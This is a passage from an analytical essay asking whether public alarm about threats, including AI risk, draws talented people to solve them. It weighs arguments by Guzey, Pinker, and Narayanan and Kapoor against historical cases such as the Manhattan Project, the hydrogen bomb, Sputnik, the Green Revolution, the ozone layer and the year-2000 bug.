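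Guzey's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning about AI. Guzey asks what would happen to Yudkowsky's career if the danger turned out not to be real. He contrasts Yudkowsky with Bostrom, who did not centre his whole career on AI risk and who, by Guzey's account, now considers the risks overblown. Two people are very little evidence, and cause and effect could be reversed, since the people most convinced of a danger are the most likely to devote their careers to it.

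The incentive is real, but cancer researchers have it too, and few people think they are keeping cancer going. Any of their colleagues would become famous by curing it, and outsiders can count how many patients survive. A field in which nobody can measure the danger has neither check. Guzey's argument is therefore stronger for speculative risks than for familiar ones. This also suggests that researchers could address the problem without leaving the field, by stating in advance what evidence would show that the danger had fallen.

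Guzey also complains that talented people were diverted from other valuable work. He thinks that some of the smartest people of a generation got stuck on frightening thought experiments they met in high school or college, and he asks how many diseases they might have cured and how much great art they might have made. He assumes they would otherwise have done inspiring work. Some might have, but others might have written trading software, and he doesn't estimate the proportions.

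Guzey makes an exception for a giant asteroid due to hit the Earth in ten years. Working on that would be "amazing", he writes, because it is a concrete problem and people would deal with it and move on rather than build careers on it. But we would have ten years' warning only because some astronomers had made a career of watching for objects that almost always miss, and his exception leaves out that dull, permanent work.

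### Is the argument about alarm or about AI?

Pinker grants that climate change and nuclear war will take "immense effort and ingenuity" to mitigate. Guzey would be glad to see people work on the asteroid. Neither objects to people working hard on a threat he believes in, so they may object only to alarm about threats they consider imaginary, rather than to alarm in general.

People could still disagree about alarm even if they agreed on the size of a threat. Pinker and the climate campaigners he criticises agree that climate change is real and unsolved. He still thinks that telling people they are doomed will make them less likely to act, and the campaigners could still reply that polite concern has achieved too little. Experiments could help to settle that disagreement. Guzey's worry about careers would also remain, since a real danger can support a self-serving profession. For AI, though,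 far more of the disagreement is about whether the threat exists.

The two questions are hard to keep apart because people have to decide whether to raise an alarm before they know whether the threat is real. Let *p* be the chance that it is real, *B* the good the alarm would do in that case, and *C* the harm it would do otherwise. Raising it is worthwhile on average if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If *p* is 1%, *B* has to be more than 99 times *C*. People who fear human extinction will say that *B* is far larger than that. But *B* includes only the good that the alarm itself does, so if researchers would have solved the problem anyway, *B* is close to zero however terrible the threat. The claim that alarm is unnecessary is therefore about *B*. Pinker's examples of false alarms are about *C*, and his treatment of AI is mostly about *p*.

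In 2018 Pinker listed annihilation by AI among the threats that struck him as a new version of the year-2000 bug. He thought that people who expect machines to seek power were confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate, which evolution gave humans but designers need not give machines. He also thought it absurd that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would give it control of the universe without testing it. In 2019 he added that nobody builds a complex technology to pursue one goal at any cost, and that even his food processor has a safety guard.

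Pinker was writing years before the public had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, so these remarks are a poor guide to current systems. But they do show what quiet problem-solving would mean for AI. He expects engineers to make their machines safe as part of making them work, just as they do with kitchen appliances. Whether they will do so depends on whether failures in testing are small enough to learn from and whether the companies are able to wait.

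The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more developed version of this position in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. They argue that even when AI methods improve quickly, businesses and public bodies adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to adapt. They don't deny that AI can do serious harm, but they want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning the ability to limit and recover from damage whatever its source. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations for fear of superintelligence, partly because that would concentrate power.

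Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with several forecasters who expect much faster progress. Both groups accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until much more general and capable systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them in the near future. They disagreed mainly about whether that was likely to happen soon. The answer affects whom to recruit. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the useful safety work will fall to people who already protect hospitals, banks and software from ordinary failures, and they may need better tools and additional colleagues much more than a warning about extinction.

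## Recruiting scientists in the nuclear era, 1939 to the early 1960s

Between 1939 and 1957, American scientists heard three warnings that an enemy might be about to overtake them. The first, in 1939, was that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The second, in 1949, was that the Soviet Union might be first to build a hydrogen bomb. The third came in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik and many Americans concluded that it was also training far more scientists than the United States. Some of the best physicists in the world answered the first warning, but very few established physicists answered the second, although the proposed weapon was about a thousand times more powerful. After the third, large numbers of students entered graduate school.

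The most destructive of these weapons attracted the fewest senior people, so the size of the danger can't be the only thing that affects recruitment. People still disagree about whether fear of the bomb led to its creation, but even recruits who made the world more dangerous are evidence of what makes people join.

### A letter and six thousand dollars

Albert Einstein and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had both left Germany because of the Nazis, wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* reprints the letter, which only Einstein signed. He warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that one bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph, where he wrote that it had stopped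 selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American work.

Einstein suggested only that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and find extra money for university laboratories, partly from private donors. He didn't propose a crash programme or ask the government to recruit scientists.

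Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, waited until he could deliver the letter in person because he feared Roosevelt might overlook or misunderstand it. Sachs read it aloud on 11 October and, according to the Library of Congress (2020), stressed the dangers of this research in German hands. Roosevelt set up a committee. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he provided $6,000, and the full industrial effort began more than two years later, on the day before Pearl Harbor. The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

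The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, argues that the letter made little difference. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. The British MAUD Committee then worked out that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought, and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure they understood. He persuaded Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, who took the work away from the American committee and sped it up. Wellerstein thinks the United States might well have had a bomb at about the same time even if Einstein had never written. He also notes that after the war the government slipped copies of the letter into its official account of the project, which helped to justify the bomb by associating it with a famous pacifist.

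Nobody can rerun the war to check this, as Wellerstein admits, but the order of events fits Hamming's view that a problem becomes important only when somebody has a reasonable way to attack it. A frightening letter from Einstein, the most famous scientist in the world, led to a committee and a small grant, whereas a later calculation that the bomb was practical led to an enormous programme.

But alarm had helped produce that calculation. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the British project, writes in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today) that Britain began its research because scientists feared Hitler would get the bomb first. So the warning had most of its effect indirectly, by leading a few able people to find out whether the problem could be solved.

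### The people who feared a German bomb

In April 1933 Hitler's government stripped "non-Aryan" academics of their teaching posts. A quarter of Germany's physicists lost their jobs, including eleven past or future Nobel Prize winners, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Scientific Exodus* (2014). An American committee for displaced scholars welcomed more than 300 people between 1933 and 1941, about 100 of them physicists. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller both reached the United States in 1935. Enrico Fermi came after Mussolini passed anti-Semitic laws in 1938, because his wife was Jewish.

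These scientists, some of the most famous in the history of the bomb, were already physicists, and persecution had brought most of them to Britain or America before anyone discovered nuclear fission. The alarm led them to change their research, which is an important effect, but it did not draw them into physics. Without Hitler's racial laws, American recruiters would have had far fewer of them to approach.

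The refugees and their colleagues also had unusually good reasons to believe the warning. They knew the German physicists personally and knew how good they were. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*, a collection of testimony about why people joined, the physicist Leona Marshall Libby recalls that the project's leaders had gone to school with these men. She says the leaders were terrified and their terror spread to everyone else. Most of the public would have had trouble imagining an atomic bomb, let alone judging whether the Germans could build one.

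Rotblat thought of the bomb in early 1939, after he found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. He describes what followed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. At first he put the idea aside, but he kept worrying that German scientists would have it too. After months of thought, he justified the work on the grounds that a British bomb could deter Hitler from using his own. That August he took his calculations to his old professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no errors in them. Wertenstein refused to advise him but said he would not do such work himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat took a research plan to James Chadwick, the head of his laboratory in Liverpool.

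He says that fear of the Germans was his only reason. If so, his is a very clear case of fear drawing a scientist into the work. But for several months, fear alone was not enough to make him start. He also needed a moral justification for the work and an invasion that made the threat immediate, and it helped that he already had a laboratory.

Fear also seems to have affected how hard people worked. John Shacter, an Austrian chemical engineer at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, remembered working day and night because he thought that whoever got the bomb first would win the war. But most people with urgent war work put in long hours, so Shacter might have done the same in an aircraft engine factory.

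### Recruits who did not know the purpose

The famous scientists were a tiny part of the Manhattan Project's workforce. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a formerly secret personnel report to put peak employment at 125,310, in the middle of 1944. Most of these people built or operated the huge plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington State. Los Alamos and its related sites never had more than a couple of thousand employees, under 2% of the peak.

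The project had to recruit many more people than it employed at its peak, because so many left. By the end of 1946 it had made about 610,000 hires. Wellerstein estimates that it took around 485,000 people to produce the wartime bombs. Construction at Hanford lost an average of 20% of its workers every month, with three resignations for every dismissal. Of those who resigned, 26% cited illness, 20% complained of working or living conditions, 19% were moving elsewhere, and only 2% complained about pay.

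The vast majority of these workers did not know what they were making, so they can't have joined because they were afraid of a German atomic bomb. Some came for the money. Kattie Strickland, a Black janitor at Oak Ridge, was not allowed to live with her husband, but thought she was rich because she had never seen such wages. Others came because of the war. Dorothy Wilkinson went to Oak Ridge straight from high school after her brother died at Pearl Harbor. She was responding to a catastrophe that had already happened, and would presumably have accepted any war job that seemed useful.

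Fear of Germany better explains why the scientists who knew the aim joined, but they had other motives too. Robert Christy joined the Chicago laboratory because the work there was more interesting than teaching twelve hours a week at the Illinois Institute of Technology. He later went to Los Alamos because Robert Oppenheimer asked him, and like most of Oppenheimer's students, he would have followed him "to the ends of the earth". John Wheeler, the leading physicist at Hanford, associated the work with adventure and compared it to the first steamship and the first aeroplane.

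The chemist Glenn Seaborg recruited people without telling them about the bomb or the Germans. He told them that the work was "more important than the discovery of electricity" and that he would explain when they arrived. Seaborg said this almost always persuaded them to come. His success is evidence that a recruiter can attract able people by offering them a part in something historic, without mentioning catastrophe, though people who defend alarm often treat high stakes and fear as the same thing. Still, everyone Seaborg approached knew there was a war on, and could guess that a secret project had something to do with it.

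The museum chose whom to quote, so this testimony doesn't show how common each motive was. Fear probably mattered a great deal to the small group who started the research, and less to those who joined once the project had famous leaders, good laboratories and interesting problems. By then, a physicist who wanted to work with the best people in the field had a strong reason to join, whatever he thought about Germany.

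### When the German threat had gone

If people stay in a job only because of a threat, we would expect them to leave when it disappears. In late 1944 it became clear that Germany had no serious bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In his obituary of Rotblat in *Retrospective*, John Holdren describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

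In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", Rotblat later tried to explain why his colleagues had stayed. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their predictions would come true, and thought that the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would harm their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience. He thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide what to do with it.

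On this account, many people who had joined out of fear no longer needed it to keep working. They had spent a year or more on a fascinating problem, among friends, and were close to finishing. Rotblat later called this inertia. A warning can apparently bring people into a field and then have almost no effect on whether they stay.

But this is an imperfect test, because most of Rotblat's colleagues did not know what he knew. Rotblat says that Chadwick, who saw high-level intelligence, told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. The historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed Rotblat, was surprised by the date and said that Los Alamos heard much later. Stan Norris, who wrote a biography of the project's director, General Leslie Groves, says in a comment on a post by Wellerstein that Groves was convinced there was no German bomb effort by about the beginning of December,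 but tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. Groves seems to have believed that fear still helped to motivate them.

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test in July. After the surrender, nobody at Los Alamos could have been working to beat Hitler, yet the work did not slow down and there was no wave of resignations. This is better evidence than the events of December, although ten weeks is a short time in which to decide to leave, and the bomb was nearly ready by then. The United States was also still fighting Japan, so that war had replaced the war with Germany as a justification for the work. Some scientists, especially in Chicago, became alarmed about how the government might use the bomb. They wrote a report and a petition about it, which they could do without quitting.

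Leaving was also harder than leaving an ordinary job. When Rotblat asked to go, security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the accusation was nonsense, but they made him promise not to tell anyone his real reason for leaving. Younger scientists depended on the project to defer their military service. A physicist who stayed may therefore have been enthusiastic, indifferent or cautious.

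Rotblat's own departure may also be less simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the authorities partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Groves was then quarrelling with the British about French scientists who wanted to return to Paris and see their old boss, a known Communist, and it suited Chadwick to remove anyone else who wasn't British. Rotblat also had a wife in occupied Poland. He published his account only in 1985, and warned that he had left out personal matters, which he said were not unimportant.

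His moral reasons may still have been sincere. He moved into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. But he is the only well-known example of a scientist who left once the danger that recruited him had passed, and he may have had to leave anyway, so there is even less evidence that scientists do this. His opinion of those who stayed may also be unreliable, because he had made the opposite choice and was writing forty years later. He may have underestimated how many had scruples, particularly since he could not discuss his decision with them at the time.

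### One acceptance from 120

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller thought the United States should respond by building a hydrogen bomb, and warned fellow scientists that America might otherwise fall dangerously far behind. In January 1950, President Truman ordered work on it to continue. Despite official support, an obvious rival and Teller's persuasiveness, the project had trouble recruiting senior physicists.

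The most striking evidence is a story about Wheeler's recruiting. He had interrupted a fellowship in France to join the work at Los Alamos, and in 1951 he set up a Princeton branch, Project Matterhorn B, to do calculations for the hydrogen bomb. Physics and History's *The New Super*, a blog post adapted from a history of the American weapons laboratories, says that he wrote to or telephoned 120 prominent theoretical physicists and that only one, the Berkeley astrophysicist Louis Henyey, agreed to help. Wheeler filled the other places with people who had not had time to establish themselves.

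The post gives no source for the number 120. But Kenneth Ford, a student of Wheeler's who worked at both sites, describes the same shortage in an essay for the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015). He names only three senior people who joined the hydrogen bomb effort full time: Wheeler, Teller and Lothar Nordheim of Duke University. The others were staff who had stayed at Los Alamos after the war, a few young recruits, and three eminent consultants, Fermi, Bethe and John von Neumann. A photograph from 1952 shows most of the Princeton team, and Ford says that only two of them were over 30, Wheeler and the distinguished mathematician Salomon Bochner. Henyey was therefore not Wheeler's only established colleague, though he may have been the only physicist to accept.

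An acceptance rate below 1% seems very low, but no exact comparison exists. Most professors would turn down a request to drop their research for a secret calculation, whatever the stakes. Seaborg's claim that his wartime pitch almost always worked suggests that something had changed, but he was recruiting during a world war and may have remembered his successes better than his failures.

The project did attract talent. In October 1949 Teller sent the director of Los Alamos a list of about 28 scientists to recruit. Fermi was at the top, but most of the others were still working on their doctorates. So Teller was looking for young people from the start, before the established ones had refused. The list included Richard Garwin, who was 21 and had just finished his doctorate. Fermi considered Garwin his best student ever, and Garwin went on to play a central part in designing the first device.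 A study that measured talent by citations or prizes in 1949 would have missed him.

The team was also big enough to test its device on schedule in November 1952, less than three years after Truman's order. Teller had estimated in 1944 that about a hundred scientists and technicians could do the job. A project that needs so few people can go ahead even if most of the profession refuses to join.

### Why so many refused

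Ford gives several reasons why physicists older than him were reluctant. Most had done war work and felt they had done their part. Some thought teaching and research mattered more. Others did not want to build a hydrogen bomb, which they considered unimportant or odious. Wellerstein (2019), in *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues*, adds that opponents questioned whether anyone could build it, and that recruiters struggled to get leading scientists to move to New Mexico.

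Location is the easiest of these explanations to test, because the project moved to an office near Princeton. If remoteness had been the main obstacle, the move should have attracted a good number of senior people, but by the blog's account it attracted one. Location may still have put off some people, since a professor in Chicago or California would have had to move house to work in Princeton. Wheeler also wanted the move so that his family would have a more stable life.

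Doubts about the technology were reasonable in 1950, because nobody had a workable design until March 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one. Scientists who learned of it quickly changed their minds. Oppenheimer had opposed the project, but he soon recognised that the new approach would probably work, and the government's scientific advisers, whom he chaired, recommended a test that June. If doubt had been the main obstacle for everyone else, the new design should have made recruitment easier, but it was secret. Wheeler could not tell the physicists he approached that the problem had become more tractable, which was his best argument for joining.

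Moral objections were serious and public, which they had not been during the war. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat. But the mere possibility of a hydrogen bomb made many prominent scientists ask whether it was right to build one. In October 1949 Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote that the weapon's limitless power made its very existence "a danger to humanity as a whole". Fermi nevertheless thought America would have to build it if the Soviets did, and later became one of the three consultants.

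Fermi changed his position on the hydrogen bomb several times. He supported it during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, urged work on it from 1947 and opposed it again in 1949. Oppenheimer's views also shifted back and forth. Galison and Bernstein use this history to argue against the usual picture of two fixed camps. These reversals also make moral objection a less complete explanation for the refusals, because a scientist could sincerely condemn the weapon and later help build it.

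Fatigue and a preference for other work seem to explain the refusals best, because they also explain why those who came were young. Ford was 24 in 1950, and most American physicists older than him had already contributed to one war. They had gone back to universities, started their own research and taken on students. Someone who had just finished a doctorate had much less to give up and could gain a lot by working with Fermi and Bethe. Moral objection explains the age difference less easily, unless older physicists were more troubled by the weapon. They may have been, since some of them had helped to destroy Hiroshima. But nobody surveyed the 119 physicists who turned Wheeler down, and many probably had more than one reason.

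Physicists' fears also changed between 1942 and 1950, and I think this matters as much as any of the other differences. During the war, almost every physicist who was frightened of the bomb was frightened of Hitler getting it, which was a reason to join. By 1950, Teller was warning of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, while Fermi and Rabi were warning of any hydrogen bomb. A physicist who believed both warnings had strong reasons both to join and to stay away. Many physicists took the danger very seriously but disagreed about what would reduce it, so the refusals don't show that physicists had become complacent.

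Ford was persuaded by much the same argument as Truman. He trusted the United States, but not the Soviet Union, with powerful weapons, so he thought the world would be safer if America developed them first. But he also says he joined partly to follow Wheeler, as Christy had followed Oppenheimer. In the 1960s the Vietnam War changed his view of his own country and he gave up secret work, although he never regretted joining.

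### Bethe and the Korean War

Bethe had opposed the hydrogen bomb but then went to Los Alamos to work on it. By his later accounts, the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 helped to change his mind. At first, though, he hoped to prove that nobody could build the bomb, because then the Soviets could not build one either. He also thought that others would do the work if he stayed away, and that he might be able to argue for disarmament from inside. After the new design of 1951, he could no longer hope that the bomb was impossible.

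The war seems to have made him willing to take part, but it did not convert him to Teller's view. He first hoped to show that the danger was imaginary, so a list of the talented people who responded to Teller's alarm would include someone who had wanted to disprove it. In 1952 the two were still arguing, in secret memoranda, about whether the project had gone too slowly.

The Korean War had less effect on others than one might expect. Ford had already decided to join when he heard, while driving to Los Alamos, that it had broken out. When Wheeler appealed to the 120 physicists in 1951, American soldiers had been fighting in Korea for months, but almost all of the physicists still refused. The enemy in Korea was an ally of the Soviet Union but did not threaten the United States as Germany and Japan had. It was also not obvious how a hydrogen bomb would help to win the war.

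### Sputnik and the student boom

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Eleven months later, President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which committed about $1 billion over four years. It paid for student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. It also authorised 1,000 graduate fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three, though these were open to students in many subjects besides science.

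American universities awarded fewer than 200 physics doctorates a year before the Second World War, about 500 a year in the mid-1950s and around 1,500 a year by 1970. The number then fell to roughly 1,000 a year by 1980. The successes of wartime physics and the military money that followed had already more than doubled the annual number of new physicists before Sputnik was launched.

The length of a physicist's training makes the effect of Sputnik harder to see. A student who began a doctorate in the autumn of 1958 would have finished in about 1964, so few of those who finished in 1960 or 1961 can have entered the field because of Sputnik, although new funding may have kept some from dropping out. A fifteen-year-old who was inspired by Sputnik to become a physicist would not have been ready for a first research job until about 1970.

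By the late 1960s, jobs in physics were hard to find. The alarm that had encouraged people to begin forty-year careers in the field had lasted only a few years. The government had cut its spending on physics, and the Vietnam War had damaged relations between universities and the military. In 1968 about a thousand physicists signed up for the American Institute of Physics' job placement service, which had about 250 positions to offer. In 1971 it had slightly more applicants and only about 50 positions.

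The alarm also rested partly on a misunderstanding. Throughout these years, politicians, journalists and physicists repeated the claim that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The historian David Kaiser's *The Physics of Spin* (2006) traces this claim to careful studies of Soviet education, the best known by Nicholas DeWitt, a researcher at Harvard. DeWitt had warned that the two countries' degrees were hard to compare, partly because many Soviet students took evening or correspondence courses and many trained for very narrow specialities. The Soviet lead was in engineering and other applied subjects, and the United States was ahead in science and mathematics.

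People who wanted more money for physics had little reason to mention these qualifications. The shortage of scientists, like the missile gap a few years later, was a frightening comparison with the Soviet Union that few people checked. If the United States did have a shortage, it was of engineers, so the figures gave the government no particular reason to train more physicists. The alarm brought money and students into science, but it did not reliably direct them to the subjects that needed them.

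It is much harder to say whether the students were especially able. When a field triples its output of doctorates in about fifteen years, the average new entrant may well be less gifted, because the most enthusiastic students would have come anyway. But loans and fellowships may have brought in brilliant people who could not have afforded to study before. A proper test would compare the later work of people who entered before and after 1957, and would have to allow for the many in the second group who could not find research jobs.

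There is some evidence that larger classes affected how students learned. Kaiser found that as quantum mechanics classes grew in these years, teachers spent less time on what the theory means and more on standard calculations, which are easier to teach and mark in large numbers. This may have been just what employers wanted from young physicists in 1960, but it was not obviously the best preparation for students who the country hoped would make great discoveries, and it would have affected the most talented students as much as everyone else.

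## Who solved the problem: famine, ozone, the year-2000 bug and COVID-19 vaccines

The nuclear alarms led people to build weapons, so they are a poor guide to whether warnings help remove a danger. Famine in Asia, the loss of the ozone layer, the year-2000 computer bug and COVID-19 are more useful cases, because people averted or at least reduced these threats, and all four came with loud public warnings. The questions for each case are who did the decisive work, what motivated them, and whether the warnings brought them money, laws or colleagues they would otherwise have lacked.

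### Famine and the wheat breeders

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. He wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over, and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes. He also wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, if ever. The book sold about two million copies. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere did kill many people in the 1970s, but far fewer than he predicted.

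When the book came out, farmers in India and Pakistan were already growing the wheat that would prove him wrong. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder, had spent more than twenty years developing it in Mexico. Borlaug (1970) explains in his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, that the work began in 1943 after the Mexican government asked the Rockefeller Foundation for help. Mexico was importing more than half its wheat, and its farmers harvested an average of 750 kilograms per hectare.

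To save time, the team grew two generations of wheat a year instead of one. They sowed near sea level in Sonora in autumn, as the days grew shorter, and at 2,500 metres near Toluca in summer, as they grew longer. Wheat that did well in both places also did well in many other countries. As farmers used more fertiliser, the plants grew so heavy that they fell over, which kept yields below about 4,500 kilograms. So in 1954 the breeders began crossing their wheat with Norin 10, a very short Japanese variety. The dwarf wheats they released in 1961 could yield 9,000 kilograms under ideal conditions, and by 1970 the Mexican average was almost 3,000.

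Scientists in India and Pakistan began testing the dwarf wheats in 1963. India imported 18,000 tons of seed in 1966 and Pakistan 42,000 tons a year later. Between 1965, a record year in both countries, and 1970, the wheat harvest rose 63% in India, from 12.3 to 20.0 million tons, and 83% in Pakistan, from 4.6 to 8.4 million. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits Borlaug with saving millions of people from starvation. His contribution was large, but nobody can know how many people would have died without the new wheat, since both countries might have imported more grain. Borlaug himself shared the credit with thousands of scientists and millions of farmers, and stressed that farmers using the seed also needed fertiliser, loans and a fair price for their crop.

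The Mexican work owed little to curiosity, although it looks like a success for quiet problem-solving and Borlaug called it a "quiet revolution". The programme had few scientists and needed results quickly, so it discouraged what he called "irrelevant academic butterflies". He also had no patience for perfectionists who spent their lives seeking an ideal variety and never helped a farmer. His methods were closer to those of the engineers in Project Hindsight than to Flexner's ideal of useless knowledge.

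In the same lecture, Borlaug also warned of the "Population Monster" and said that the new crops had put off famine for about thirty years. Thirty years later, in *The Green Revolution Revisited and the Road Ahead* (Borlaug, 2000), he was still warning about rapid population growth. He and Ehrlich feared much the same thing, but Borlaug thought that better farming could hold off famine while birth rates fell, whereas Ehrlich thought it was too late for that.

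The people who paid for the work had fears of their own. Advisers to the Rockefeller Foundation argued in 1951 that hungry countries might turn to communism. In 1968 William Gaud, head of the American government's aid agency, popularised the term "Green Revolution" by contrasting it with the Soviets' red revolution. A severe drought in 1965 and 1966 had made India dependent on American grain, which gave its ministers a strong reason to take a risk on foreign seed. Alarm therefore probably helped to spread the wheat, but it was mostly felt by officials and philanthropists, and it began long before Ehrlich's book.

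The book came too late to contribute to the crop breeding. Its readers gave their time and money mainly to population control, and some of the measures governments took in its name were brutal. India sterilised around eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under duress. Ehrlich did not cause that policy, but the same fear lay behind it. Birth rates fell in most of the world, and demographers still disagree about how much family-planning programmes contributed. Pinker gives most of the credit to people who chose smaller families as they escaped poverty and illiteracy.

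There is little sign that the public alarm brought talented people into agriculture. Two years after *The Population Bomb*, Borlaug complained that there were too few able scientific leaders to spread the new methods, and that many agricultural scientists in rich countries had deserted the field for reasons of prestige. But a reader of Ehrlich could not have trained as a plant breeder in two years, so Borlaug's complaint doesn't settle the matter. The field certainly lacked prestige. *Forgotten Benefactor of Humanity*, in *The Atlantic Monthly*, remarks that hardly one American in a hundred could have recognized Borlaug.

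### The ozone layer

The ozone story began in the early 1970s, when the British scientist James Lovelock used a very sensitive detector he had invented to look for CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic. CFC-11 is one of the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, industrial gases that companies sold for use in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Lovelock found it everywhere he looked, and the total was close to all that industry had ever made.

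Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, says in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995) that he took it as a scientific challenge to find out whether chemists understood enough to predict what would happen to such a molecule. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which had funded his work on radioactivity since 1956, let him look into it on condition that he used money it had already promised him. Mario Molina, who had just joined the group, chose the problem from several that Rowland offered him. Neither had significant experience of atmospheric chemistry. Molina had been curious about science since boyhood, and Bonolis, in *Prof. Dr. Mario José Molina*, quotes his memory of turning a spare bathroom into a laboratory.

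The two men found that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroyed CFCs. The molecules drifted upwards for decades until, at about 25 to 30 kilometres, ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, loses it in a second reaction, and can then react with more ozone. Each chlorine atom could destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules, and industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops, so what had begun as a scientific question was now a serious environmental problem.

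Earlier alarms had some influence even on this work. Scientists were already arguing about whether exhaust from supersonic airliners would destroy ozone. In 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out the chlorine reactions because they were interested in volcanoes and in exhaust from the planned space shuttle. Rowland and Molina then identified a far larger source of chlorine.

They published in 1974 and called publicly for a ban. In 1975 two groups sent up balloons and found CFC-11 in the stratosphere at almost exactly the levels the theory predicted. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but other uses kept growing. The concentration of CFC-11 in the northern hemisphere rose from 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, started looking for substitutes after the first warnings,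 then largely stopped around 1980, when it no longer expected governments to impose further limits. After a decade, a correct and well-publicised warning from excellent scientists had achieved only part of what they wanted.

In May 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone readings over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from 300–320 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Rowland calls this the greatest surprise in the ozone story. The station had opened for a year of international geophysical research in 1957 and 1958, not to look for damage from CFCs, and it used an instrument that Gordon Dobson had designed in the 1920s. If its staff had stopped taking these dull readings in 1975, the world would have learned of the hole later.

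The ozone hole attracted at least one outstanding researcher. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist of about thirty, proposed that reactions on the surface of polar clouds were freeing the chlorine, and led an expedition to Antarctica in 1986 to test the idea. Further measurements the next year convinced most scientists. But Solomon already worked on the stratosphere, and the hole was also an appealing scientific puzzle, so it is hard to say whether the puzzle or the threat drew her.

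Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after Farman's paper, and agreed to halve the production of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to an almost complete ban in rich countries by 1996. The hole was only one reason they moved so fast. Diplomats had begun negotiating before its discovery, and American producers had begun to support international limits in 1986, partly because they feared that the United States would otherwise restrict them but not their foreign competitors.

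After the treaty, manufacturers still needed a new refrigerant. Industrial chemists already knew of HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine, but they had to find a cheap way to make it, test whether it was poisonous and develop lubricants that worked with it. DuPont and its British rival ICI opened plants within a few years. Electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with other solvents, or redesign the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. The people who made the ban affordable worked for salaries, and they did so after the law had guaranteed their employers a market. DuPont already had much the same talent in 1980, when it stopped searching for substitutes.

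Their motive also affected what they produced. HFC-134a met the law's requirement by sparing the ozone layer, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut back on that family of chemicals too. The ozone hole still forms each spring, and scientists expect it to heal around the 2060s.

### The year-2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive computer memory by writing 1968 as 68. Such a program would read 2000 as 1900, and might then treat a new credit card as expired or calculate a baby's age as a hundred. In the 1990s many people warned that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail together at midnight on 31 December 1999.

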